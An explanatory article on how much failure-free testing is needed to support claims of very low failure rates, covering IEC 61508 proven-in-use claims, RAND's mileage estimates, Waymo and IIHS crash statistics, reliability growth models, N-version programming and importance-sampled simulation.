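A "proven in use" claim argues that software is reliable enough for a new job because it has worked well in earlier ones. It appeals to anyone who wants to use an existing product that its makers did not develop to a safety standard. Annex D of IEC 61508 Part 7 gives guidance on such claims, including a table, reproduced by Daniels and Tudor, of the failure-free history required for each of the standard's four safety integrity levels. For continuously operating functions at 95% confidence, the table requires 3 million hours for the lowest level and 3 billion for the highest.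 These figures are ten times Ladkin's because each level covers a tenfold range of failure rates, and the annex uses the stricter end of the range while Ladkin uses the less strict end.

The annex is less clear about when the table applies. Jones (2022) quotes four of its requirements for test inputs in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*. Two require the same distribution as in operation, one requires a uniform distribution over all possible inputs, and one requires equal testing of each program property. A failure-free test with uniform inputs gives no direct bound on the failure rate in real use unless the real inputs are also uniform.

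Ladkin and Littlewood describe a common kind of claim, in which a client wants to run a safety function on a real-time operating system (one designed to respond within fixed time limits). The function is at the second-highest level, so it must fail less than once in 10 million hours. The client has detailed logs of about 100 million hours in which the function never failed. The formula requires only 30 million hours for 95% confidence, so the claim appears well supported, although the annex's table would require 300 million.

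The first difficulty is deciding what counts as a trial. Adding up hours assumes a constant failure rate, which there is little reason to expect from a system that accumulates data as it runs. A more natural trial is a complete run from start-up to shutdown. Its input is everything the operating system received during the run, including the order and timing, and such a sequence will almost never occur twice.

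Ladkin and Littlewood conclude that the numbers would be valid only if the future use reproduced exactly the sequences in the logs, and they cannot see how anyone could show that it would. This condition seems too strict. A pollster can learn about a population without interviewing everyone in it, and similarly the past and future runs only need to come from the same distribution. But the client has no good way to show that either, because the new application will send the operating system different inputs at different times, and the logs contain no repeated sequences from which to estimate frequencies.

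Annex D nevertheless describes its approach as particularly appropriate for operating systems, which Ladkin (2016) calls "woefully misleading". The 2010 edition is still in force, but the wording may change in the next one. According to Genorma's catalogue entry, *IEC 61508-7 ED3*, voting on the new edition closed on 13 November 2026, and its text revises Annex D with further explanations and examples. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

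Claims from service history are easier to defend for systems that reset after each demand, but such systems often have too little history. Strigini and Littlewood imagine a plant whose shutdown system has faced only ten real demands since the plant opened. If the system succeeded on all ten, the 95% upper bound on its probability of failure on demand is 0.26.

Daniels and Tudor reject the Bernoulli model for most software but accept that it may be justified for something like a simple interlock with no stored data. Ladkin and Littlewood require proof that the model's conditions hold, so the two positions are close in practice, and neither pair would accept the client's claim.

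### A reviewer's checklist

- Which exact version of the software produced the evidence, and is it the version that will go into service? Without a justified exception, count only the exposure since the last change.
- What counts as one trial, and what data survive from one trial to the next?
- Where did the input frequencies come from? Estimate how often real use could produce inputs that the test left out, and compare that with the failure probability in the claim.
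- Is the longest single run in the test at least as long as the longest run expected in service?
- Which dates, loads, hardware and outside signals did the test never vary?
- For each kind of dangerous failure, has anyone shown that the oracle catches it?
- How many runs did the testers start, how many did they report, and who decided which to leave out?
- Did the testers fix the length of the test and the number of allowed failures before they began?

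## How many miles an automated vehicle must drive

In debates about automated cars, the benchmark is usually human drivers rather than a fixed failure rate. This benchmark is demanding because deaths are rare relative to the distance people drive. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on US roads in 2013, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Someone who drove 12,000 miles a year would need about 7,600 years to cover the average distance per death.

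### The RAND calculations

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how much test driving it would take to measure automated cars against that rate. They answered three separate questions, although people often quote "billions of miles" as the answer to all of them.

Automated vehicles must drive at least 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. This figure comes from the failure-free formula.

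The figure of 8.8 billion miles is the distance needed to measure the cars' death rate to within 20%. The random error in a count of x deaths is about √x, so a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96√x on either side. For that to be 20% of x, x must be (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At the human rate, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. An insurer setting premiums might want this precision, but telling a safe car from a very dangerous one requires far less.

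It takes 5 billion or 11 billion miles to show that the cars are better than human drivers if their true death rate is 20% lower, or 0.872 per 100 million miles. The formula is

n = λ(car) × [z / (λ(human) − λ(car))]².

With z = 1.645, the value for 95% confidence, n is 5 billion miles. Over that distance the cars would cause about 43 deaths and human drivers about 54, a gap just large enough to show that the cars are safer. If the cars by chance caused slightly more deaths than expected, the test would miss the improvement, so it has only 50% power, meaning a 50% chance of detecting a real improvement. Raising the power to 80% means adding 0.842 to z, which increases n to 11 billion miles.

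Kalra and Paddock repeated the calculations for injuries and crashes, using the rates that reach official records:

| What the testers want to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Injuries (77) | Crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, after a test with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
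| A 20% improvement on human drivers, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The 11 billion depends heavily on the assumed improvement of 20%. For a 5% improvement, Kalra and Paddock get 215 billion miles. Larger improvements need far less driving, but their formula becomes unreliable because it assumes a fairly large number of deaths. For a 90% improvement it gives 70 million miles, which is less than the failure-free minimum. Counting deaths exactly, as in the test plans that allow a few failures, gives more sensible numbers:

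| True improvement on the human death rate | Miles for at least 80% power | Deaths allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 billion | 12 |
| 80% | 580 million | 2 |
| 90% | 435 million | 1 |

Driving these distances was not practical in 2016. Google's 55 test cars had driven 1.3 million miles in automated mode in about six years. Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars, larger than any they knew of, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. It would have taken this fleet 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive 11 billion. They concluded that test driving alone could not establish the cars' safety before release.

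### Waymo's record

Ten years later, Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, has driven almost exactly the RAND minimum. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, according to the company's online safety hub. The total was 170.7 million at the end of 2025, according to an earlier update. The cars now cover more than 4 million miles a week (Waymo, 2026), roughly ten times the pace of RAND's imaginary fleet.

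Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed, and 82% fewer that injured anyone. These figures include crashes that other people caused.

The comparison for serious injuries rests on very few Waymo crashes. A 94.8% reduction, or 55 fewer crashes, implies that Waymo had 3, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. This matches the city counts of one crash in Phoenix and two in San Francisco.

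Waymo does not report deaths separately because it says it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. But at least two fatal crashes involving Waymos occurred in its five areas before July 2026. In January 2025, an empty Waymo stopped at a red light in San Francisco was involved in a crash that Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* calls the first fatal one involving a fully driverless vehicle. The newsletter says Waymo was not at fault. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, near Phoenix, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then hit the motorcycle, according to Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault*. Waymo told the regulator that its car had been slowing to turn right and giving way to a pedestrian, according to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*.

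A benchmark for Waymo's fatal crashes has to use the same measure as Waymo's data, which count the company's vehicles involved in crashes. RAND's figure of 1.09 per 100 million miles is for people killed, across all roads and vehicles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, collected crash records for four of Waymo's five areas. Excluding freeways, these records show 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over the distance Waymo drove.

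The table gives exact Poisson intervals, a standard method for small counts, and treats the human rates as known.

| | Serious injury or worse | Fatal |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo crashes in 271.3 million miles | 3 | 2 |
| Crashes expected at the human rate | 58 | 6 |
| Waymo rate per 100 million miles | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.2 to 3.2 | 0.1 to 2.7 |
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 21 | 2.2 |
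| Waymo compared with human drivers | 85% to 99% lower | Between 96% lower and 21% higher |

Waymo's rate of serious crashes is clearly much lower than that of human drivers. Its rate of fatal crashes is probably lower too, but a fleet only as safe as they are would have two or fewer such crashes about 6% of the time. A third fatal crash that the press missed would weaken the evidence further. The benchmark is also rough, since it covers 2021 to 2024 and does not weight the cities by how much Waymo drives in each.

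A comparison that leaves out crashes Waymo did not cause must also leave out human drivers who were not at fault. Without those crashes, Waymo has no fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, and the failure-free formula gives an upper bound of 1.1 per 100 million miles, half the human rate. But that human rate includes many drivers who did nothing wrong. If half the human drivers in fatal crashes were blameless, removing them would lower the benchmark to 1.1 as well, and the comparison would again be inconclusive. The same problem will arise with a death in Dallas in August 2026, after the period covered by the data and outside the five areas. A car hit a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026).

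The count of three serious crashes may be too low. Waymo adds a crash to this category only after it obtains a police report confirming the injury, and until then it marks the crash as "unknown". In June 2026 an SUV hit a stopped Waymo in Scottsdale, also near Phoenix, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries, according to a report reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. Waymo's figures already implied three serious crashes at the end of 2025, so the count does not seem to include this one yet. Two of the three may have been fatal, which is also a little odd because only about one in ten of human drivers' serious crashes is fatal. This could be chance, or some non-fatal crashes could be missing from the count. But even if the true count were nine, Waymo would have 84% fewer serious crashes than the benchmark.

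### Why the evidence on injuries came first

The number of miles needed to show an improvement in a given type of crash depends on how often human drivers have such crashes and on how large the improvement is. The last column below gives the miles needed for at least an 80% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that Waymo has a lower crash rate than human drivers, assuming its true rates are the ones seen so far.

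| Crash outcome | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 1.7 million |
| Airbag deployment | 1.61 | 0.29 | 3.9 million |
| Serious injury or worse | 0.21 | 0.01 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.022 | 0.007 | 415 million |

Showing an improvement in fatal crashes takes about 250 times as much driving as showing one in injury crashes, mostly because fatal crashes are about 170 times rarer. The apparent improvement is also smaller for fatal crashes, although two crashes are too few to be sure of its size. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would reach 415 million miles in early 2027.

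Jang (2026) recounts in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that Waymo's researchers reported 80% fewer injury crashes after only 7.1 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's figures are consistent with early results like this one. In their table, a failure-free test for injuries takes 3.9 million miles, and the larger distances in the bottom row are for an improvement of only 20%.

A large fall in injuries makes a fall in deaths more likely, but it doesn't show how much deaths fall. Fatal crashes in human-driven cars often involve speeding, alcohol or unbelted passengers, and Waymo argues that its cars avoid these by design. This is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but it is only an argument about causes, and it barely addresses new kinds of failure that human drivers don't have.

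### The IIHS study

Waymo has an interest in these results, so the independent check from IIHS is valuable. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. The full paper, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), gives rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, using data from 2021 to 2024 that cover 50 million Waymo miles.

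The researchers spent most of their effort deciding which crashes to count. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, required companies to report any contact that caused or might have caused even slight damage. One report describes a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. Human drivers leave many far worse crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read every report and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 64 of Waymo's driverless crashes and, to be cautious, counted all 64.

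The answer depends a lot on this judgement. If the researchers had counted all 372 driverless crashes that passed their basic checks, Waymo's rate would have been 7.4 per million miles, almost twice the human rate. If they had counted only the 25 clear cases, it would have been 0.5, or 88% below the human rate. The 95% interval of 60% to 75% fewer crashes accounts for chance but not for this choice. Police involvement gives some support for where they drew the line. The reports mentioned it in 16% of the "no" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 68% of the "yes" cases.

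Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher, based on two crashes. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. They were also rear-ended 40% less often, but the second result could be due to chance.

### Disputes over the comparison

Kalra and Paddock worried that nobody knows the human crash rate exactly. But people drive so much that random error in this rate matters very little. Waymo recalculated its airbag results as if its human data had come from different numbers of miles, and found that the confidence interval barely changed above 100 million miles. It is harder to choose the right drivers and roads for the comparison.

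The choice of human benchmark can matter a lot. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, about five times IIHS's figure of 1.27. Waymo raises its figure to account for the roughly one-third of injury crashes not reported to the police, but this explains only a factor of about 1.5. Geography probably explains much of the rest. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other nearby places, whereas Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its taxis drive most, which tend to have more crashes. Teoh and colleagues also warn that the official mileage for San Francisco jumped in 2024, possibly because of an error.

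Waymo's method better addresses the question that matters, how human drivers would do on the same streets, but it involves more modelling by the company whose cars are being tested. The overall results for injury crashes are nearly identical, with Waymo finding 82% fewer and IIHS 81% fewer. This agreement is partly luck, because IIHS also counted fewer injury crashes involving Waymo's cars. The result for serious injuries is more robust. Even if Waymo's benchmark were five times too high everywhere, human drivers would have had about 11 serious-injury crashes to Waymo's 3, a gap that chance would produce less than 1% of the time.

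Others object that the average human driver is too low a standard. Human crash rates include drunk, distracted and sleepy drivers, and Teoh and colleagues point out that beating those rates does not make a car "safe". Insurance data can partly correct for the older cars in the human average, but not for the bad drivers. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer safety equipment explains little of the gap.

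Both comparisons leave out freeways, where Waymo had driven little or not at all. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. That difference may only reflect where the taxis drive, but nobody publishes mileage by speed limit, so this can't be checked. None of Waymo's five areas gets much snow. RAND's figure of 1.09 deaths covers every road and season in the country, so it can't be compared directly with Waymo's record.

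A driverless taxi between passengers has no occupants who could be injured, and 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study involved an empty car. Jang measured the effect across all driverless operators. Someone was injured in 28% of driverless crashes, compared with 66% of human crashes, but the driverless figure rises to 44% when the car had passengers. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap. If passengers raised Waymo's injury rate in the same proportion, its 82% reduction would shrink to about 72%. This is only a rough adjustment, because trips with passengers may also differ in route and time of day. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed have fallen by just as much. That seems a convincing answer to the claim that empty cars explain most of the result.

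Waymo's crash reports usually describe other people's mistakes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that the mistakes Waymo's cars made were nearly always from being too cautious. But the companies write these reports themselves. When Jang had a language model read them, it identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which data on the point of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle. Counting crashes regardless of fault, as Waymo and IIHS do, avoids this problem.

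Waymo combines miles from every version of its software. Under the strict rule described earlier, each update would restart the count. Jang (2026) similarly argues in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* that Waymo's mid-2023 and mid-2024 software pose different risks to an insurer. Waymo answers that splitting the data would leave too few miles for each version, and that recent miles make up most of the total.

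Waymo could now analyze its serious-injury data by software version. It drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026 and apparently added no serious crashes to its count, while the benchmark predicts about 20. At that pace, a version used for only one month would cover about 17 million miles, enough to show an improvement if it had no serious crashes. To show an improvement in fatal crashes, a version would need about 136 million miles without one, which would take eight months. The record pooled across versions is reasonable evidence about how Waymo develops software, but weaker evidence about next month's version.

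### Evidence that came after deployment

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2023. By the end of 2022 its driverless cars had covered less than a million miles. By Waymo's benchmarks, human drivers would have had about two injury crashes over that distance, so even having no injury crashes would not have shown that the cars were safer. Statistical evidence that they were safer came only after release, as Kalra and Paddock had predicted. They had recommended pilot schemes, with rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in.

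Waymo uses a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence, to decide whether a release is ready, and later checks that decision against crash data. It also cites a RAND model in which releasing cars that are only slightly better than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting for much better ones. That may well be right, but following this policy requires knowing that the cars are at least slightly better, which the crash data could not establish at the start. If Waymo's cars had been only as good as human drivers, there would have been about 55 more serious crashes over the same 271.3 million miles.

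Waymo's success is also a selective example of what happens when companies learn from deployment. Cruise, a competitor owned by General Motors, stopped driverless operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. IIHS found 41 driverless Cruise crashes that a person might have reported to the police, but could not calculate a rate because Cruise did not publish its mileage, which no national rule requires companies to do. Teoh and colleagues recommend monthly mileage reports for each location, and a regulator who wants to learn from deployment would need at least those reports.

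With such reports, a regulator could catch a bad system fairly early. If a new company's cars had injury crashes at twice the rate of Waymo's human benchmark, the regulator would need about 2.4 million miles of driving data for an 80% chance of showing that they were worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would cover that in six weeks. Showing that a fleet has twice the human rate of fatal crashes would take more than 400 million miles, so a rare fault that kills people without first causing many less serious injuries could go unnoticed for years.

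## Ways of shortening the test: fault removal, redundancy and simulation

Engineers have proposed several ways to support a claim of a very low failure rate without running the full test. They can extrapolate from the faults they have already fixed, run several versions of a program and take a vote on their outputs, or use a simulator that produces dangerous situations far more often than they occur in real life. These methods can improve a system, and some can measure its failure rate faster. But each replaces part of the testing with an assumption, and at the lowest failure rates, checking that assumption can take as long as the testing it replaces.

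### Extrapolating from faults already fixed

If testers count only the failure-free running since the last fix, they discard the evidence from earlier failures. Reliability growth models try to use that evidence. The testers run the program until it fails, fix the fault, and run it again, recording how long each failure took to appear. They then fit a curve to the trend in these times and use it to estimate the failure rate of the latest version.

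Butler and Finelli tried this on a program from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. Over six stages of debugging, its probability of failure per input fell as follows:

| Stage | Failure probability per input |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.0026 |
| 4 | 0.0021 |
| 5 | 0.0012 |
| 6 | 0.00077 |

They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these numbers:

ln p = 0.236 − 1.415i,

where i is the stage. On this line, each fix divides the failure probability by about four. Their target was again a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing in ten hours at ten inputs a second, which allows 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The line first falls below that at the 24th bug, so the testers have to find and remove 23. The 23rd bug has a failure probability of 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ and takes an average of 1.07 × 10¹⁴ inputs to appear. At a tenth of a second per input, that is 340,000 years. The other five programs in the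 experiment gave between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Better data would make little difference. The last bug the testers must remove has a failure probability above the target, since otherwise they could leave it in. On this line, its failure probability is at most four times the target. A system exactly at the target takes 1.14 million years on average to fail once, so finding the bug takes at least a quarter of that time. With the model, the testers skip only the final step. The saving is larger when the line is steeper, and the 45,000-year program had the steepest line of the six, with each fix dividing its failure probability by 37.

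The extrapolation also assumes that the line through six points holds for another eleven orders of magnitude. The later points already depart from it, since each fix after the third stage divided the failure probability by only about 1.5. A line through the last four points reaches the target after nearly 70 bugs instead of 23.

Littlewood and Strigini found a similar slowdown in test records from a command and control system. They used a growth model to estimate its mean time to failure at different points in debugging:

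| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to failure | Test time ÷ mean time to failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 71 |

Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total test time grew almost twelvefold, while the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. If that pattern continued, making the program ten times more reliable would take about eighty times as much testing. A failure-free test at 95% confidence takes only three times the mean time to failure it demonstrates. The comparison is slightly unfair, because debugging also makes the program more reliable, while a failure-free test only measures its reliability.

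The returns diminish because faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and fixing them makes less difference. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) puts the share at over 60% for large IBM systems. One such fault adds 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. Testers would be very unlikely to find it, yet if the failure were catastrophic, that fault alone would exceed the aviation limit by a factor of more than twenty.

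Growth models are also too optimistic about fixes. Most assume that every fix works, or that the bad ones average out. A model can allow for a fix that does nothing by adding one parameter, but a fix can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how bad that fault could be. Littlewood and Strigini see no remedy except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure, which is the test that using the model was supposed to avoid.

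The models can work well for modest targets. Testers can run several on the same failure record, check how well each predicted the failures that followed, and use the best. But Zhao and colleagues warn that even a model that is usually accurate for a system can occasionally be badly wrong. Such an error may be tolerable for a program that should run for a thousand hours between failures.

### Several versions and a vote

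Identical copies of a program share every design fault, but programs written by different people might not. In N-version programming, N teams each write a program from the same specification without consulting each other. All the versions run together, and a voter outputs the majority answer.

If the system can fall back on a safe state, two versions can be enough. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red when its two programs gave different results. The Airbus A310 had two programs for its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their results differed by too much.

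The appeal of three versions is easy to see from the arithmetic. Butler and Finelli suppose that each version has a probability p = 10⁻⁶ of failing on any execution. The system fails if at least two versions are wrong at once. If they fail independently, the probability of this is

3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹².

At one execution a second, the system fails about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ times an hour. A single version would fail 3.6 × 10⁻³ times an hour, so voting seems to make the program 330,000 times more reliable. It also seems to shorten the test. Demonstrating a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ per execution for one version, at 95% confidence, takes three million failure-free executions, or five weeks. Demonstrating 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour directly would take more than 30,000 years.

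All of this assumes that the versions fail independently, so that the probability of two given versions failing together is p × p. Without independence, Butler and Finelli say, the system's probability of failure in an hour could be anywhere from 0 to about 10⁻². The upper end is nearer 5 × 10⁻³, because the system fails only when at least two versions fail, but even that is higher than the failure probability of one version alone.

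Testing cannot establish whether versions fail independently at such low failure rates. The system fails whenever any two versions fail together, so showing that it fails less than once in a billion hours requires showing that each pair fails together less often than that, which takes as long as testing the whole system. Shorter tests can be badly misleading. Suppose each version fails 10⁻⁵ times an hour and coincident failures occur 10⁻⁷ times an hour. In a hundred years of testing, each version would fail about nine times, and there is a 92% chance that no two would fail together. If none did, the testers would naturally conclude that the versions were independent and calculate a system failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is over 300 times too low.

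A more elaborate model could include a term for coincident failures, but experiments can measure that term only for programs that fail often enough to give data. Experiments can therefore refute the assumption that failures are independent, but they cannot confirm it for programs with very low failure rates, where it matters most.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system that decided from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

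Most of the programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates. On two of the 1,255 inputs, eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, but the evidence was much stronger than that, since the count was 100 standard deviations above the expected number.

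Some programs' failures overlapped almost completely. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on all of them too. This casts doubt on a related shortcut, in which developers run two versions on a huge number of inputs and assume that both are right whenever they agree. If these two programs had produced the same wrong outputs, using the Californian one as the test oracle would have hidden all 323 of the Virginian one's failures.

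The shared mistakes were subtle, and Knight and Leveson did not think the specification had caused them. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Other programs tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking only for an angle of zero, although an angle of 180 degrees also makes a straight line. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

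The published counts also show how much voting would have helped. The table gives averages over every group of three programs from the 27, where a group fails if at least two of its programs fail on the same input.

| | Failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| Average single program | 702 |
| Average group of three, if failures were independent | 1.1 |
| Average group of three, from the actual coincidences | 37 |

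Voting would have cut failures by a factor of 19, a worthwhile improvement, but an engineer who assumed independence would have expected a factor of about 640. The gap could be far larger for better programs, because the failure rate predicted under independence falls with the square of p, while the number of shared faults may not. If voting also cut failures by a factor of 19 for Butler and Finelli's three versions, the system would fail about 2 × 10⁻⁴ times an hour instead of 10⁻⁸.

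One objection is that students writing programs of at most about 1,000 lines are a poor guide to industry. Knight and Leveson replied that the program by their most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs. They also cited a report of common faults in about half of the redundant software systems in practical use in Europe. Advocates of N-version programming were not persuaded, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing the work. But Butler and Finelli report that other researchers' experiments confirmed the result. The original claim also covered only one application and left open whether a larger number of versions might be reliable enough.

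Writing several versions of a program independently used to be too expensive. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and people are experimenting with the idea again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). If one model writes all the versions, there is probably less reason to expect different mistakes than there was with students at two universities. Using many versions can still help. No more than eight of the 27 student programs ever failed on the same input, so a majority vote of all 27 would have been right on every input. The voting system might have been extremely reliable, but a million inputs without a failure would show only, with 95% confidence, that its failure probability was below 3 × 10⁻⁶ per input, as they would for any program. Diversity is a sensible defence against design faults, and nuclear regulators require it in some reactor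 systems, but the whole system still has to be measured.

### Making rare events common in a simulator

Most driving is uneventful, so nearly all of a faithful simulation provides no information about crashes. Importance sampling simulates dangerous events more often than they occur in real driving, then reweights the results to correct for the difference.

Suppose a vehicle ahead brakes very hard on one trip in 10,000. An automated car crashes on one in a hundred of those trips and never otherwise, so its crash probability is 10⁻⁶ per trip. Plain simulation would need about 50 million trips to produce 50 crashes. Now suppose the simulator makes the vehicle ahead brake hard on half of all trips. In 10,000 trips there will be about 5,000 with hard braking and about 50 crashes. Each crash gets a weight equal to the real probability of hard braking divided by the simulated one, which is 0.0001/0.5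 = 0.0002. The estimated crash probability is

50 × 0.0002 / 10,000 = 10⁻⁶.

This is the right answer, from 5,000 times fewer trips. In general, if P(x) is the real probability of a run x and q(x) is its probability in the altered simulation, the estimate from n runs is

(1/n) Σ P(x)/q(x), summed over the runs that end in a crash.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average, as long as q gives every possible crash some chance of happening, but a single estimate can be far off. Suppose the car has another fault, unrelated to braking, that also causes a crash on one trip in a million. The true crash probability is now 2 × 10⁻⁶. The 5,000 simulated trips without hard braking have only a 0.5% chance of revealing the second fault, so the estimate will almost always stay near 10⁻⁶, half the true value. If the fault does appear, that one crash has a weight of about 2, and the estimate jumps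 to 2 × 10⁻⁴, a hundred times too high. The method speeds up the search only for crashes in conditions that the designers, or their software, have identified as likely to be dangerous.

### Accelerated tests of automated cars

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) describes an early full-scale attempt. The researchers simulated an automated car sharing a two-kilometre stretch of Californian highway with five other cars. Neural networks drove the other cars, imitating human drivers in traffic videos. To find a useful q, the computer ran a batch of simulations, picked out the most dangerous 1%, shifted the cars' starting positions, speeds and driving styles towards those, and repeated the process. The search came to favour simulations in which the other cars boxed the automated car in and those behind it drove 20% faster.

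The altered simulations produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain ones. For one event with a probability of around 10⁻⁵, 100,000 plain runs gave a standard error of 14 in a million, and 100,000 altered runs gave 9 in a million. But finding q had already taken 500,000 runs. Plain simulation with all 600,000 would have had an error of about 5 in a million, so it would have been better for that single estimate. Altered simulation is more efficient when the search for q takes less computation, as it did for a second, camera-based driver, or when the event is much rarer.

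Feng, Sun and colleagues achieved a much larger reduction in testing in 2023. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, they trained a neural network to decide when a nearby car should do something dangerous. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error, failed because almost every moment of driving is safe and gives the network nothing to learn from. The researchers discarded the safe moments, over 99% of the data, and trained on the rest. On a simulated two-lane highway, they needed an average of 91,000 tests to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, compared with 190 million for plain simulation.

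They also checked the answer by brute force, running 234 million plain simulations of normal traffic. These produced only about 37 crashes, a rate of 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ per test. In the hostile traffic the car crashed about 20,000 times as often, on 3.2 × 10⁻³ of tests, but after weighting, the two results agreed to within the precision of the tests. This is good evidence that the weighting works, although nobody could repeat the check for a crash rate thousands of times lower. The simulation also covered only road layout and moving vehicles, not things like weather and roadworks.

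Members of the same group have since proposed an independent safety assessment based on the method. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied it to Autoware, an open-source driving system, at the University of Michigan in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. Autoware passed 6 of 14 basic tests of driving skill. In the test with a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, it hit the pedestrian 79% of the time. It then drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated town, among vehicles that sometimes made deliberately dangerous moves. After weighting, its crash rate was 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile, or one crash every 330 miles. The rate for human drivers was 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ per mile, a thousand times lower.

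The laps also revealed faults. At one roundabout, Autoware tried to steer around a vehicle that was edging in, then got stuck. The developers fixed this after the researchers reported it.

A system this bad is easy to identify, since even plain simulation would produce a crash every 330 miles. Showing that a system is safe is much harder, because the simulator must accurately model events that happen once in hundreds of thousands of miles.

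### How simulator error limits the claim

The Michigan simulator's human drivers sometimes fail to notice a nearby vehicle. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the researchers adjusted how often this happens until the crashes matched real statistics. When only simulated human drivers use the roads, they crash 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ times per mile, compared with a real figure of 3.00 × 10⁻⁶. This close match is therefore partly a result of the tuning. It also concerns crashes between human drivers, who may behave differently around an automated car.

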